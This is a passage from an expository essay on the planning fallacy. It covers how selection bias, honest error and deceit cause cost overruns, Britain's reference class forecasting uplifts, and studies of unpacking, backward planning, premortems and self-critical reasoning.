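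Their model also implies that a ministry can't prevent disappointment by requiring a more favourable forecast before it approves a project. Approved projects will fall even further short of their forecasts on average, because a project then needs a larger error in its favour to get through. They will still be better on average than the projects approved before.

Software companies face the same problem when they bid for work. Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, points out that a proposal based on too low an estimate is more likely to be accepted. Economists call this the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose five firms bid for a job that would take any of them 1,000 hours, and their estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of 200 hours. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 770 hours. If the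 client picks that firm, the job will run over by about 30%. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, report that most surveys found average overruns of 30–40%, and that 60–80% of projects ran over in effort or time.

The five firms are only an illustration, and many software projects never go through a bidding round. But selection would help explain Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's finding that professionals tend to underestimate large projects but not small tasks. A manager usually just hands someone a small task, whereas a large project often has to beat other bids or other uses of the money. Large projects also have more steps that can go wrong, so selection is not the only possible reason.

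### Telling the three apart

We can't tell from overruns alone whether forecasters made mistakes, lied, or had plans selected because their estimates happened to be too favourable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that estimates for American roads may be more accurate because states receive most highway money by formula and so have less reason to understate costs. But if roads don't compete for the money, selection has less effect too, so greater accuracy wouldn't show which explanation is right. Better tests would look at estimates that the usual comparison leaves out.

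| | Honest bias | Selection | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost estimates for rejected projects | Too low | Too high on average | Too low, if their promoters also lied |
| A new, independent estimate by the same people after approval, with nothing at stake | Still too low | Right on average | Right on average |
| What forecasters privately believed at the time | The published figure | The published figure | A higher figure |

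Rejected projects are the hardest to study because nobody builds them, so nobody learns what they would have cost. Researchers could instead study projects that go ahead almost regardless of the estimate, such as replacing a collapsed bridge on a main road. If these overran their estimates by as much as other projects, selection could not be the main cause. Researchers need internal documents or interviews like those Wachs conducted to detect deceit, and people who have lied have little reason to cooperate.

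Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that needs data only from completed projects. If selection causes the overrating, the projects that turn out worst should be the ones the forecasts overrated most, because a poor project needs a large error to win approval. An evaluator who overrates every project equally would not produce this pattern. But a dishonest promoter also has to exaggerate more for a poor project than for a good one, so the test can't distinguish selection from deceit.

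### Where selection falls short

Selection is least able to explain the overrating when people have only one task and someone else assigned it. In the tutorial study by Buehler and colleagues, the students all had to complete the same computer tutorial, so none had picked it for looking quick, yet they still finished later than they had predicted. The people Byram asked to build a computer stand hadn't chosen that task either, and they also took much longer than they expected.

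Someone with an assigned task may still choose how to do it, so some selection remains. Gelman's post deals with plans that contain several decisions. If a planner takes the better-looking option at each one and then adds up the estimates, she will overrate the whole plan. Suppose a job has ten steps, and at each step she chooses between two equally good methods whose time estimates have errors with a standard deviation of one hour. On average, she will underestimate each step by 0.56 hours and the whole job by 5.6 hours. The optimizer's curse can therefore affect someone who considers only one plan, if she built it from many small choices.

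Choosing the best-looking plan could explain part of the error in a long project such as an honours thesis, where students also have some choice of topic. It is a less convincing explanation for a tutorial that took about an hour, and it can't explain Byram's origami experiment, in which a reward for speed shortened people's forecasts without giving them a different set of tasks to choose from.

The optimizer's curse might explain why some of a student's earlier projects were late, but not why she ignores them when she makes her next forecast. Ignoring past projects is central to the planning fallacy. If the projects she chose have usually taken 30% longer than she expected, she can add 30% to her next forecast without knowing why they ran over.

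## How well does the outside view correct the error?

If a planner adds 30% to a forecast because her projects usually take 30% longer than she expects, she is using her own past forecasts as a reference class. In the 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a less demanding correction, which moves a forecast towards the average outcome of similar cases. It is easier to use because the forecaster doesn't need to know what anyone had predicted for those cases, but it leaves some of a planner's optimism in place.

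### Moving an estimate towards the average

Kahneman and Tversky designed the procedure for a conversation between an expert and an analyst, and illustrated it with a publisher predicting the sales of a book. The publisher first chooses a reference class, such as other books on the same topic. She then describes how sales vary within that class, including the average and the share of books that sell more than a given number, such as 15,000 copies. Next, she intuitively estimates this book's sales from what she knows about it. Suppose the average is 4,000 copies and her estimate is 12,000.

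She then has to judge how well this kind of knowledge predicts sales, expressed as a correlation between 0 and 1. If she has kept records of her predictions, she can calculate it. Otherwise, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often she could tell which of two new novels will sell more. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so they double her success rate and subtract 1. If she would be right 80% of the time, the result is 0.6. In the final step, she keeps that fraction of the distance between her estimate and the average:

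4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

The analyst explains the calculation, and the publisher decides whether to adopt the new figure, keep her old one or choose one in between.

Kahneman and Tversky call the pairs method a crude approximation, and its inaccuracy can matter. If predictions and sales both followed bell curves, ordering 80% of pairs correctly would imply a correlation of about 0.81, and the corrected forecast would be nearly 10,500.

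The procedure corrects people's tendency to match their predictions to their impressions. For example, an editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of its rivals will predict sales in the top 5%. That would be right only if his impressions predicted sales perfectly. If they were unrelated to sales, his best forecast for every book would be average sales. Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse shrinks ratings for much the same reason.

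Now suppose that theses in some department take an average of 56 days from a certain stage, that a student estimates 34 days for hers, and that such estimates have a predictability of 0.5. Her corrected forecast is

56 + 0.5 × (34 − 56) = 45 days

This is sensible if her estimate is unusually early for her class. She may really be faster than most, but about half of her apparent advantage is probably error.

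But if all the students are optimistic, so that their estimates average 34 days while their theses take 56, the procedure raises their average forecast only to 45 days. Half of their shared 22-day bias remains. The problem is worse when forecasts are more informative. With the thesis students' correlation of .77, the procedure would raise the average forecast only to 39 days.

The bias remains because the procedure assumes that people's estimates are too extreme but correct on average. To remove a shared bias, a planner also needs a record of past forecasts. If earlier students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, a student who predicts 34 should expect to take 56. A student who predicts 44 should expect to take about 61, if forecasts and outcomes vary by similar amounts and predictability is again 0.5.

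Kahneman and Tversky suggested a check to catch extreme predictions, but it could also reveal a shared bias. They proposed asking an expert what proportion of similar cases made a better impression than the current one, and what proportion had a better outcome than the one predicted. A student might consider her thesis plan about average but predict a completion time that only one thesis in five has beaten. Her forecast would then be too optimistic, even though her impression of the plan is moderate.

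Kahneman and Tversky also recommended asking by what percentage a project will exceed its budget, instead of what it will cost. People think about the parts of the project when asked about cost, but remember how earlier budgets turned out when asked about overruns. Kahneman and Tversky liked this approach because it makes very different projects easier to compare. It also solves the problem of shared bias, because an overrun is the gap between a forecast and an outcome.

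### Linking past delays to the present job

In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Buehler and colleagues later tested a simpler way of using the past in their fourth study, in which 123 students predicted when they would finish a computer tutorial due in one or two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first group only made a forecast. The second first reported how close to the deadline they usually finished similar assignments, and read an instruction to keep those experiences in mind. The third also had to link their past to the tutorial by working out the date on which they would finish if they behaved as usual, and writing a plausible story, based on their own experience, in which that happened.

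| | Forecast only | Recalled the past | Linked the past to the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days predicted | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Average days taken | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average error | 1.3 days too early | 1.0 day too early | 0.1 days too early |
| Average miss, early or late | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Recalling the past did little to reduce the bias, even though the students had just reported that they usually finished close to the deadline. When students linked their past experience to the tutorial, almost all of the bias disappeared, and twice as many met their own forecasts. They did so by predicting later dates, not by finishing the tutorial faster than the others.

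The individual forecasts were no more accurate than before. Students who made the link still misjudged their finishing times by about two days on average, but they were about as likely to finish early as late. Their forecasts correlated somewhat more strongly with the outcomes (.75, against .60 for students who only made a forecast), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The exercise may also have worked so well partly by luck. The students finished this tutorial earlier than they usually did, so a forecast based entirely on their past would have been about two days too late, a larger error than the one it was meant to correct. Students who made the link predicted a date between their usual one and the one they hoped for, which turned out to be almost exactly right. For a tutorial that students tended to put off until the last day, the same compromise would have been too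 optimistic.

It is also unclear why making the link helped. Only 12.5% of the students who did it mentioned past experience when they wrote down their thoughts. Perhaps the story about finishing at their usual time helped more than the statistics did. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that students ignored a worst case they had imagined, but a story about finishing at the usual time is harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

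### Uplifts for railways and roads

Governments have tried the outside view on a much larger scale. Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for major public projects in 2003, and *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) showed transport planners how to apply it. Analysts collect finished projects of the same type and calculate how far each exceeded its estimate. From these overruns they derive an uplift, a percentage that planners add to the estimate for a new project. The uplift depends on how much risk the government will accept. If it accepts an even chance of going over budget, planners add the median overrun. If it wants an 80% chance of staying within budget, they add the overrun that 80% of past projects did not exceed.

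This method uses overruns on past projects, as Kahneman and Tversky had recommended, so it can remove a bias that all planners share. Forecasters also don't need to know what caused the overruns. Whether planners were too hopeful, promoters lied or governments picked projects whose estimates happened to be too low, the overruns already include the effect.

The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) provides a much larger set of reference classes than Flyvbjerg had. The figures below compare final costs with estimates made at the full business case stage, when the government decides whether to build.

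| Type of project | Number of projects | Average overrun | Uplift for an even chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 28% | 20% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 44% | 13% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 42% | 0% | 50% |

A railway estimated to cost £100 million would therefore get a budget of £119 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget, or £160 million for an 80% chance.

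For every type of project, the average overrun is higher than the median because a few projects go very badly wrong. Suppose a government funds ten IT projects at £100 million each and adds the median uplift, which is zero. About half of the projects should stay within budget, but the government should expect to overspend by about £420 million in total. This estimate may be too low, since the published averages leave out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end.

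The uplifts depend heavily on the data. Flyvbjerg's original uplifts for rail were 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 68% for a 90% chance, according to a later article of his quoted in *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The uplift for an even chance has since halved, while the reference class has grown from 46 railways to 355. The larger class contains a different mix of projects, so the fall may not mean that planners have become better at costing railways.

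These percentages measure overruns from a basic estimate that leaves out any allowance for risk, but planners normally add one before they set a budget. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* warns that an optimism bias of 20% does not mean that official forecasts were 20% too low. With the uplifts and allowances then in use, rail costs rose by an average of only 7% as projects moved through the stages of development.

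### Did British forecasts improve?

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared overruns in Britain before and after the change. For the earlier period, Park used a study that the Treasury commissioned in 2002, which found an average overrun of 38% across 50 large public projects. For the later period, Park found an average overrun of 5% across 39 transport projects that each cost over $100 million, won approval after 2003 and were finished before 2019.

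This is a large drop, but the two sets of projects differ. The Treasury's study covered large public projects in general, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads. In the Department for Transport's 2020 data, British road projects exceeded their basic estimates by an average of 20%, so 38% is probably too high a starting point for them.

An uplift also reduces overruns by arithmetic. If a road estimated at £100 million costs £120 million, the overrun is 20%. If planners add 15% to the estimate and the road still costs £120 million, the overrun is about 4%. The budget is more realistic, but the planners know no more about this road than before.

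Park's data suggest that this is roughly what happened. Individual projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. Large errors remained even though most of the bias had gone, as with the students who linked their past to the tutorial.

Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners had not used reference class forecasting. British budgets were supposed to be sufficient half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. American budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of the projects did. The British result could be luck, since if each of the 39 projects had an even chance of staying within budget, a result at least this good would occur about one time in ten. The American shortfall is too large to be luck. This comparison is better evidence for the method than the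 drop from 38% to 5%, because it measures each country's budgets against their own target.

Average overruns were fairly similar, at 5.3% in Britain and 7.7% in the United States. To compare them on equal terms, Park recalculated the British budgets as if they too had been meant to be enough 70% of the time. This turned the British overrun into an underspend of 4.7%, and the difference between the countries became statistically significant. For roads alone, the difference still did not reach the usual threshold for significance.

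Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method could also correct for deliberate understatement. In 2006 Flyvbjerg wrote that it had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of bad forecasts. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should still help if an independent agency did the checking, because the method relies on past results instead of the promoter's claims. Park concludes that the British data support Kahneman. The data are consistent with his view, but confirming it would require some measure of how much of the earlier overrun was due to deceit.

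Park's figures exclude cancelled projects and cost increases before a project was fully designed, when much of the increase occurs. If uplifts made planners more careful only at the final stage, this study would overstate the benefit.

### Bias, complexity and ways round an uplift

Peter Love, who studies construction, and several colleagues attribute overruns mainly to the complexity of large projects, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting, rather than to bias. Cantarelli and colleagues summarise their objections in a review of 61 articles on reference class forecasting. Love's group points out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that teams produce most estimates for large projects, so one person's optimism may have little effect. They also call an uplift a "contingency on a contingency", because planners add it to estimates that already allow for risk.

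Flyvbjerg and several co-authors replied that the root cause of overruns is bias, not scope changes or complexity. They again argued that overruns are too one-sided to be random error, but Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that selection could produce the same pattern.

Even if Love is right about the causes, his objection is a weak argument against uplifts. If complex projects usually cost 30% more than planners expect, a government should allow for another 30% whether the planners were biased or only surprised. Double counting is a risk, but planners can avoid it by applying the uplift to an estimate without contingency, as the 2020 data require.

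The cause of the error matters more when people know that an uplift is coming. Suppose a promoter believes that a railway will win approval only if its budget is no more than £100 million, and the uplift is 40%. He can submit an estimate of £71.4 million, which the uplift raises to £100 million. An honest planner would have no reason to do this. The project's large overrun will eventually enter the reference class and raise the uplift, so later promoters will have to understate their costs even further to get the same budget.

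A larger budget can also encourage people to spend more. If contractors know that the government has set aside an extra £40 million, they have less reason to save money, and others may ask for additions to the project. The project would then finish close to its budget partly because the budget had risen. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend having one team make the original estimate and another, independent team apply the uplift. Others propose withholding the extra money from project managers until something goes wrong.

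Most of the studies in their review favour reference class forecasting, but many cover only a few projects or apply the method to old ones whose costs were already known. One negative result comes from Themsen (2019), who followed a Danish public project worth billions of kroner and found that the method did not make its cost estimates more accurate. In his view, everyone who produces an estimate has an interest in the result, and a statistical adjustment doesn't remove it.

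Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) examined whether the method would have led to better decisions about 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. It would have prevented some projects that lost money, but also some that were worth building. Overall, the projects would have performed no better economically. Applying the same uplift to every dam raises all their estimated costs without helping planners identify the bad projects.

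Both sides of the argument about bias could cite HS2, the high-speed railway under construction between London and Birmingham, as evidence. When the government approved construction in 2020, it allowed up to £44.6 billion at 2019 prices, including contingency. By early 2024 HS2 Ltd, the public company in charge, expected the line to cost between £49 billion and £57 billion at the same prices. In June 2025 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told Parliament that she saw no way for trains to be running by 2033 as planned. She blamed constant changes of scope, ineffective contracts and bad management. Love could point to the changes of scope, and Flyvbjerg could reply that the scope of large railways usually changes and that planners should have expected it.

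Even a budget with an 80% chance of being sufficient will be too small for one project in five, so HS2 does not refute reference class forecasting. But it shows how little protection an uplift offers when a government has one enormous project instead of hundreds of ordinary ones, because savings elsewhere are unlikely to make up for an overrun of several billion pounds. It is also hard to say which earlier projects HS2 should have been compared with. Britain had finished only one other high-speed line, the link to the Channel Tunnel. The Department's rail class is much larger, but it includes light rail and urban railways, and only 18 of its 355 projects are British.

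### Which cases count as similar?

Every project belongs to many classes. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. The author's other books are the most similar, but there may be only two or three. Books of the same general type, such as hardback novels, number in the thousands, but many have little in common with the new one. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

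The choice of reference class can change a forecast greatly. In the 2020 data from the Department for Transport, the median overrun for bridges and tunnels was 20% worldwide but 51% in Britain. A British bridge estimated at £1 billion would therefore need a budget of either £1.2 billion or £1.51 billion to have an even chance of staying within it, depending on the class used. The British class looks more relevant but contains only six projects, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference. According to the Department's report, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for a useful forecast.

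Some projects have no obvious reference class. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan (2024) suggest comparing one with other projects that were similarly new and complex. Graham Winch, who studies project management, recommends measuring how unusual a project is before deciding what to compare it with. This could help with HS2, which may have more in common with other large, complex projects than with an ordinary railway.

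A planner who wants a low figure can get one by choosing a favourable reference class. Someone renovating a kitchen might compare it with all kitchen renovations, those in old houses or those by the same builder. If the average overruns are 30%, 45% and 10% respectively, she can choose the builder's record and call her forecast an outside view. Even an honest planner who tries several classes and prefers the most encouraging one will usually be too optimistic, because the optimizer's curse applies to reference classes as well as plans. If she keeps searching in order to make her plan look better than it is, she is exploiting a method meant to correct her optimism.

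She can protect herself by choosing the class before she looks at the outcomes, or by asking someone with no interest in the project to choose it. She could also calculate a forecast from each reasonable class and report all of them. If they range from 10% to 45%, she learns that her overrun is hard to predict, which she would not see from a single figure. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) proposed a more formal solution, in which the forecaster keeps a broad class but gives more weight to the cases most like her own. Her judgement of similarity can still be biased, but she can no longer exclude an inconvenient case altogether.

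People also use the term "outside view" for methods that involve no reference class. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, complained about this in *Taboo "Outside View"*, a 2021 post on LessWrong. He listed several things people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas because they sound strange. Some of these may be good habits, but evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't support them. For example, Park's results on roads don't justify dismissing a friend's business plan because it sounds "weird". Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the particular method instead.

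### When the details should count for more

Kahneman and Tversky's procedure gives the details of a case more weight when forecasts based on such details have been accurate in the past. They cite weather forecasters, whose ranges for the next day's temperature contained the true value about as often as the forecasters expected. Forecasters see similar conditions many times and learn the result the next day. A minister who approves one high-speed railway in a career does not get that practice.

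Details also become more useful as a project advances. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, in which reference class forecasting gave the most accurate cost forecasts before the design was ready. Once there was a detailed design, statistical models based on the design's estimates were more accurate.

In a 2015 rail study for the Department for Transport, Bert De Reyck and colleagues similarly recommended that planners use uplifts in the early stages and later replace them with a quantitative risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and cost of particular problems. They found that forecasts at Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's tracks, were quite accurate when planners had done such an assessment.

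That finding may not apply to large new railways. According to the 2020 update, most of the projects in Network Rail's database were maintenance and improvements, with a median cost of only £650,000. The update recommends keeping the 2015 guidance for work of this kind. In its own data on new railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, the worst overruns became less extreme as projects advanced, but more typical overruns did not shrink steadily. Planners of a large project therefore still have reason to consult the record of similar projects after they have a detailed design. According to the update, combining the two approaches should produce the best forecasts.

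A planner with no statistics on her own forecasting can test her reasons for expecting a better result than similar projects had by asking whether the planners of late projects could have given the same reasons. Most of them probably also had a capable team and a careful schedule, so these are poor reasons for optimism. But if engineers have already finished digging a railway's tunnels, they can rule out one of the delays that affected earlier railways. They should then compare the remaining work with what other railways still had to do at the same point, since overruns measured from the original approval include problems this project has already got past.

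## What other checks do people put on their own plans?

A planner with no record of similar projects can still review her plan in a way that makes its faults easier to see, show it to someone else, or keep her forecast and make herself more likely to meet it. Psychologists have tested several of these checks, but often measured only whether people's forecasts got longer. A longer forecast is better only if the original was too short, and nobody can know that until the job is done.

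### Listing the parts

Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, describe a study in which Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Some answered straight away, while others first listed everyone they planned to buy a present for. Those who made the list gave longer estimates.

Psychologists call this unpacking, and the idea comes from research on probability. People think a death from "natural causes" is more likely when they consider cancer, heart disease and kidney failure separately than when they make one overall estimate. Naming the parts reminds them of possibilities they would have missed. Similarly, someone who thinks of "the presents" as a single job may forget to include two of her cousins.

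Kruger and Evans also compared forecasts with outcomes, and found less bias after unpacking. But people underestimated the time in all of these studies, so anything that raised the estimates would have helped. In *Bigger Not Better*, Peetz, Buehler and colleagues tested whether unpacking corrects errors or just produces larger numbers. They asked people to predict their spending, including in situations where people usually predict it fairly well. Some listed their expected expenses before forecasting, and the others afterwards.

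| Spending on | Forecast without a list | Actually spent | Forecast after a list | Actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next week (first study) | $83 | $131 | $170 | $173 |
| The next week (later study) | $112 | $150 | $179 | $180 |
| The next weekend | $60 | $73 | $117 | $79 |
| A holiday | $416 | $489 | $624 | $517 |
| A single event | $48 | $51 | $105 | $80 |

The list almost exactly corrected the bias in forecasts for an ordinary week. In the other three cases, it made people overestimate by more than people without a list had underestimated. Unpacking therefore works like a fixed uplift, which raises a forecast whether or not it was too low.

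Even the accurate totals came from lists that got many of the purchases wrong. In the first study, people bought an average of 3.6 things during the week but had listed only 1.8 of them. The things they listed but never bought made up for the unlisted purchases. The study also lost 53 of its 119 recruits before the end, and the rest reported their own spending.

Unpacking can even shorten a forecast. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long they would take to format a dictionary entry. Students gave lower estimates when the question mentioned adding italics and bold type than when it mentioned no part of the job. Estimates were highest when it mentioned special phonetic characters, although the increase over the plain question was too small to rule out chance. In another experiment, people estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date after jogging. They allowed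 more time if the question mentioned taking off their running clothes than if it mentioned putting on evening clothes. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people imagine the steps after the one mentioned in more detail than those before it.

Nobody in these experiments did the job, so we can't tell which estimates were most accurate. The researchers also chose which parts to mention, whereas Kruger and Evans's shoppers wrote their own lists. Other results are mixed. Huang (2021) found that unpacking a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy among online workers. Moher (*Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*) reports five studies in which unpacking had less effect on forecasts for tasks in the distant future. That makes unpacking less useful for large projects, which people have to plan well in advance.

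### Planning from the end

Project managers often recommend starting with the last step of a plan and working back to the present. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) ran what they believed were the first experiments on this advice. They randomly assigned people to plan backward, forward or in whatever order they liked.

Three of their four experiments measured only forecasts. In one, 232 students imagined getting ready for a dinner date at eight o'clock. Those who planned backward expected to be ready 31 minutes early, compared with 43 minutes for those who planned forward and 45 for those who chose their own order. Backward planners also predicted they would finish an imaginary essay and real projects of their own later.

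In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online each named a project they had to complete within two weeks, and 125 of them later reported finishing it. The table gives their averages in days before the deadline.

| | Planned backward | Planned forward | Chose their own order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted finish | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Actual finish | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Later than predicted by | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

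In the experiment by Wiese and colleagues, backward planners on average predicted nearly the same finishing date as people who chose their own order, but finished most of a day sooner. If we combine the two comparison groups, slightly more than half of the reduction in bias came from backward planners finishing earlier. This suggests a different explanation from the researchers' own, which is that backward planning removed the bias by making forecasts later, without a matching change in when people finished. Among these 125 people, neither the difference in forecasts nor the difference in finishing times was statistically significant by itself, so the experiment can't settle how much each contributed. It also relied on self-reports and left out 36 people who had not finished when the researchers contacted them again.

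Individual forecasts were still unreliable. Backward planners' errors had a standard deviation of 2.6 days, the same as for people who chose their own order.

In most of the experiments, backward planners said the exercise had given them new insights, but these insights mostly did not explain why they predicted later finish dates. They may simply have started from the deadline and not adjusted far enough from it. In an earlier study that Wiese and colleagues cite, people predicted later dates when the experimenter had them start from the deadline instead of from today. Wiese and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because backward planners wrote out all the steps before making a forecast. To the extent that it is right, backward planning would lead even people who were already realistic to predict later dates.

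The forward planners had also written out their steps, and they were the most optimistic group, so listing the parts of a job evidently doesn't guarantee a realistic forecast. Wiese and colleagues cite other research in which detailed planning made people more optimistic.

### Looking for trouble

According to Wiese and colleagues, asking planners directly what could go wrong led to longer forecasts in one study but had no effect in two others. Newby-Clark and colleagues had found earlier that students described worst cases in detail but ignored them when they made their forecasts.

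One way round this is to have people picture themselves doing the task as an onlooker would see them. Buehler, Griffin, Lam and Deslauriers studied this technique in 2012, and Wiese and colleagues cite their work as evidence that it makes people more willing to consider obstacles. The real observers in the tutorial study also thought of more obstacles than the owners did, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Planners who imagine an observer have the advantage of knowing their own schedules, but thinking of more obstacles improves their forecasts only if they give those obstacles the right weight.

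In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. The method draws on research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) into how people explain events they imagine have already happened. That research was about people's explanations, so it doesn't show that a premortem improves a team's forecasts.

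A premortem removes one reason for ignoring bad news. Newby-Clark's students could dismiss each story about a delay as unlikely. A team that has to assume the plan failed can't do that, and a member with private doubts can mention them without seeming disloyal. But even a good plan could fail for a dozen reasons, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely failure is. The exercise may be more useful for improving the plan. If three people independently write that the steel arrived late, the team can order it sooner.

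### Keeping to the forecast

A planner can also make a forecast more accurate by changing what she does. In *Goal Implementation*, Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer discuss implementation intentions, plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". For example, someone who means to finish a report might decide that when she sits down with her coffee on Tuesday, she will open the draft before her email.

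Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, found that people completed difficult goals about three times as often if they had already decided when and where to act. This finding is only a correlation, and the people who had decided may have cared more about the goal.

Koole and Van't Spijker (2000) tested implementation intentions as a remedy for the planning fallacy. People who formed these intentions made more optimistic forecasts but came closer to meeting them, because they finished sooner. Backward planning may also have worked partly by helping people finish sooner, if deciding on the last steps first made them start some of the earlier ones in time.

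Deadlines can have a similar effect. In his overview for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler writes that students typically expect to finish well before a deadline and then finish right at it. He gave himself a separate deadline for each section of the article. Suppose a student predicts that she will finish an essay on Friday but, without a deadline, would finish the following Wednesday. If her tutor makes Friday the deadline and she meets it, her forecast is right. But she may have neglected her other courses to meet it, and her next forecast of this kind without a deadline will still be five days too early.

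This doesn't matter to someone who only needs the essay by Friday, but it matters more to someone deciding how many projects to take on, because any extra time she gives one project has to be taken from something else.

### Judging an argument as if it were someone else's

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people judge other people's reasons much better than their own. On their theory, reasoning works best in conversation. A speaker can start with a weak argument because it takes little effort, and the listener, who has to be stricter to avoid being misled, will point out what is wrong with it. In ProSocial World (2018), they describe how listeners push people with weak reasons to accept better ones or think of better ones themselves. A person planning alone produces the weak first argument and has nobody to object to it.

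In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this by tricking people into judging their own arguments. In the first of two experiments, 237 Americans answered five short logic problems and explained each answer. They then saw each problem again with a reminder of their answer, alongside a different answer and explanation attributed to "another participant", and could change their answer.

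For one problem, the researchers switched the answers. They presented each participant's own explanation as somebody else's, and they changed the reminder of what the participant had answered. People who had been wrong saw the correct answer as theirs, and people who had been right saw a common wrong one.

Of the people who did not report noticing the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. They were also fairly good at telling when their argument was bad. Of the 64 people whose original answer was wrong, 42 rejected their argument for it, compared with 18 of the 44 whose answer was right. The second experiment, with 174 people, gave similar results, with 58% rejecting their own arguments. People in that experiment had first given a quick answer and then tried to justify it. Only 14% changed their answer while trying to justify it, and they gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones.

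These results may exaggerate how strict people are with others. Anyone who rejected the argument also kept the answer they believed was their own, and some people may just have been reluctant to change. That reluctance can't easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. But people who had been wrong were now shown the right answer as if it were their own, and they may have recognised it as right without examining the argument for the other one.

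The researchers also had to exclude many participants. In the first experiment, 53% said they had noticed the switch, though only a third of them could identify the problem involved. People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice. On a sceptical reading in Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention to the problems or their own answers.

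If the result holds, people overlook flaws in their own arguments that they are capable of spotting. Similarly, Berg's circus creators judged other people's acts well but overestimated their own. The plan evaluator is therefore better than its performance on a person's own plans suggests.

People may judge an argument strictly more because they disagree with it than because someone else wrote it. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were also lax about other people's arguments if they already accepted the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report a preliminary test in which people judged equally strong arguments much the same whether they came from a trusted or a distrusted source. A friend who wants the café to open may therefore be as easy to convince as its owner. The owner would learn more from someone who doubts the café is a good idea but is willing to change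 their mind.

### Reviewers, lenders and boards

Organisations make this kind of check compulsory by requiring someone else to approve a plan before it goes ahead. A reviewer may find faults that the proposer missed, but reviewers also have interests and blind spots.

Suppose a bank lends £100,000 for a year at 8% interest. It gains £8,000 if the business repays and loses the whole loan if the business fails, so it breaks even only if the chance of repayment is about 93%. The owner may stand to gain £100,000 or lose £50,000 of her savings, in which case she breaks even at a 33% chance of success. If both put the chance at 70%, the bank should refuse the loan and the owner should want it, so the refusal doesn't mean that she has overrated her plan.

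If the bank can take a business owner's house when her business fails, it risks much less and has less reason to examine her plan. It may then approve the loan because the house is valuable, so she would be wrong to treat the approval as a sign that the business is sound.

Proposers also learn what approval boards reward. Suppose a council choosing between playground designs examines building costs closely but hardly looks at maintenance. A rubber surface costs £80,000 to lay and £2,000 a year to maintain, while wood chips cost £50,000 and £8,000 a year. Over ten years the rubber costs £100,000 and the wood chips £130,000, but the council sees a £30,000 saving on building and approves the wood chips.

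Other applicants notice which designs succeed and copy them. After a few rounds, nearly every application proposes wood chips, although nobody has lied and perhaps nobody has worked out why such designs succeed. The applications now look better to the council but are worse for the town. An applicant who understands this and chooses wood chips because of it is exploiting the council's judgement rather than her own.

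The council could correct this by comparing the maintenance bills of earlier playgrounds with what it expected to pay. It could also vary its questions from year to year, so that applicants can't prepare only for the ones it usually asks. Keeping all its criteria secret would prevent gaming too, but honest applicants wouldn't know how to improve their designs.

### Why errors survive the checks

Planners can do most of these checks in minutes, but they have to suspect a problem first, and confidence is a poor guide to when a check is needed. In the spending studies by Peetz and colleagues, people were fairly confident in their forecasts whether or not they had made a list, even though the list often changed the forecast by half or more. The students in the 1994 studies also felt sure of dates that most of them missed.

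Checking also takes time, and may not be worth it for small jobs. If a person usually underestimates an errand by five minutes, she will lose more time by planning for ten minutes than by making the error. Buehler makes this point about reference class forecasting, which he thinks may suit large projects such as building subways better than small tasks such as making sandwiches.

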